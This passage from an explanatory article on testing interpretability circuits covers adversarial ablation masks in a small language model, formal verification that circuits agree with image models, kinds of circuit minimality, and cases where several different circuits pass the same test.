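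Bushnaq and colleagues don't dismiss the six pieces, which correspond almost exactly to the two strongest paths in the larger circuit. The small circuit therefore does seem to include something the model uses, but it leaves out whatever stops other parts of the model from predicting other words. They think all 150 pieces probably play some role, since pruning would otherwise have removed them. That doesn't quite follow, because pruning can keep a piece merely because removing it would disrupt the model, as with A in the example with D. They also don't try to explain the whole circuit.

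A second prompt gives better evidence that the adversary reveals something about the intact model. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention output pieces at the last position from the intact model, the probability fell to 0.015. The pruned circuit of 158 pieces should show a similar effect if it describes the model. With ordinary masks, removing the same pieces from the circuit left the probability at about 1, which would have led a researcher to think that this layer didn't matter. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021.

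The comparison involves only one prompt, and adversarial masks lower probabilities in general, so some of the agreement could be luck. The comparison is still the right kind of evidence, because the removal from the intact model doesn't depend on the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that most circuits found with ordinary masks probably have the same fault, but they tested only circuits built from their own pieces.

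They also give a practical reason for the stricter requirement. Suppose one set of pieces explains the model's output on one input, and a second set explains its output on another. If unimportant pieces can be kept or removed in any combination, the two sets together should work on both inputs. Researchers could then combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model. With an ordinary mask, adding the second set could make the first explanation fail.

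Researchers who scale weights also don't have to choose between zeros, averages and resampled activations. The earlier dispute still applies, though, because removing a piece of a weight matrix removes everything it contributes, including any constant that later layers rely on, as zero ablation does. If the adversary ablates nodes, as the commenter proposed, researchers still have to decide what an ablated node outputs.

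### When the adversary is too strong

A strong enough adversary can break almost any decomposed model, so Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output of theirs moved from the original model's as they gave the adversary more steps.

| Steps of optimisation | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

They say the decomposition is somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160. They suspect a better method could find a much more robust one, but they don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can defeat a correct explanation by exploiting noise.

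Suppose a correct circuit favours the right answer by 10. The network's other 10,000 nodes do nothing useful, but each shifts the answer by 0.01, up or down at random. When all of them run, their shifts mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1. An adversary that looks at a single prompt can leave on only the 5,000 or so nodes that push the wrong way. Their combined push of 50 outweighs the circuit's 10, so the correct circuit fails the test.

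The commenter proposes making the adversary use one set of deletions for a whole batch. If the noise is unrelated from prompt to prompt, a node that does harm on one prompt is as likely to help as to harm on the next. In this example, the best single choice for 100 prompts has an average push of only about 4 on each, too little to change the typical answer. A node that systematically cancels part of the circuit, such as B, pushes consistently across the batch, so the adversary can still use it. However, the test may miss a failure that needs different deletions on different prompts.

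The batch rule weakens the adversary but doesn't determine how strong it should be. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no fully satisfying answer. They suggest starting with the ablations someone would realistically perform to understand or edit the model, and asking for robustness to those. They concede that the nodes in such noise examples affect the output slightly, so an explanation without them is only mostly faithful. This compromise seems reasonable, but it means a circuit passes only relative to a stated adversary. Drori had a similar reservation about causal scrubbing, which he thought was on the right track but "possibly too strict".

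### Proofs that cover every case in a region

An adversary can also search for bad inputs, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did for the IOI and docstring circuits. But a search over inputs or deletions can miss the worst case. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a continuous region.

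They prove two properties. In both, δ is the largest difference they allow between the outputs of the circuit and the model.

- **Input robustness.** The replacement values are fixed, for example at zero. For every input within a small distance of a given image, the circuit's output differs from the model's by at most δ.
- **Patching robustness.** The image is fixed. The outputs differ by at most δ whenever the replacement values are ones that the complement takes on some input in the region.

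Verifiers normally analyze one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network that outputs both answers. To check input robustness, they give both halves the same image. To check patching robustness, they run the model on any input in the region and pass its activations to the copy, which runs on the fixed image. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two answers.

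Their algorithm starts with the full network and removes one part at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can prove that the property still holds. The parts are neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other images. They also ran it with an ordinary check on sampled inputs in place of the verifier, then tested whether the property held over the whole region for the resulting circuits. The table gives the results for input robustness.

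| Images | Average parts, ordinary check | Average parts, with proof | Ordinary circuits that held | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All of the circuits found with proofs held, because the algorithm accepted no others. Their size is more informative, since a guarantee added only one to three parts on average. Obtaining the guarantee took far longer than the ordinary check, which took less than a second.

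In the tests of patching robustness, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros also worked for every replacement in the region, compared with 33% to 63% of those found with averages. Zeros did better on two of the four sets of images and averages on the other two. Circuits that pass with zeros or averages often fail with values that the model actually produces. The proven circuits were about the same size as the others, but took up to 90 minutes each.

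These networks are small image models of the kind used in verification competitions. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, though they expect their method to scale as verifiers improve. The proofs also cover only small regions around chosen images. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had earlier linked interpretability with proofs about how well a model performs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit agrees with its model.

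### Smallest circuits, and how many there are

Hadad and colleagues also prove that their circuits contain nothing superfluous, which can mean four different things. They illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six nodes compute the following values:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

The network combines all six with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂.

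| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The second example shows why removing parts one at a time isn't enough. Removing v₂ alone or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm because they cancel each other out.

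An algorithm that removes one part at a time can avoid this trap if its test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Ordinary scores aren't monotonic. In the cancellation example, A alone distinguishes the two inputs, but A and B together don't. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test combining input and patching robustness is monotonic if the replacement values cover at least the same region as the inputs and include every mixture of activations from different inputs. Their algorithm then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

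Finding the smallest circuit of all is harder. A lower limit on its size comes from finding groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. A working circuit must then be at least as large as the smallest set that includes a part from every group. The search covered groups of up to three parts. Some circuits from the faster algorithm matched the lower limit exactly, which proves that no smaller circuit would work.

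A circuit can be proven minimal without being unique. The toy network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. All five fail if an adversary can leave nodes outside the circuit running. For example, switching on v₂ breaks the circuit that contains only v₁. The smallest circuit that passes consists of v₁ through v₅, which includes every node that ever changes the output. The stricter test therefore gives a single circuit here, but that circuit is nearly the whole network and doesn't show that v₁ already has the right value.

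In other networks, several different circuits can pass even when an adversary chooses which parts to ablate. If two identical parts both produce the right output and either is enough, a circuit with just one of them passes whatever happens to the other. The Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small may create the same problem. A circuit that relied on them for copying could pass without including the ordinary Name Movers, which do most of the copying in the intact model. The ordinary Name Movers would still do the copying if the adversary left them on, and the backups would take over if it ablated them.
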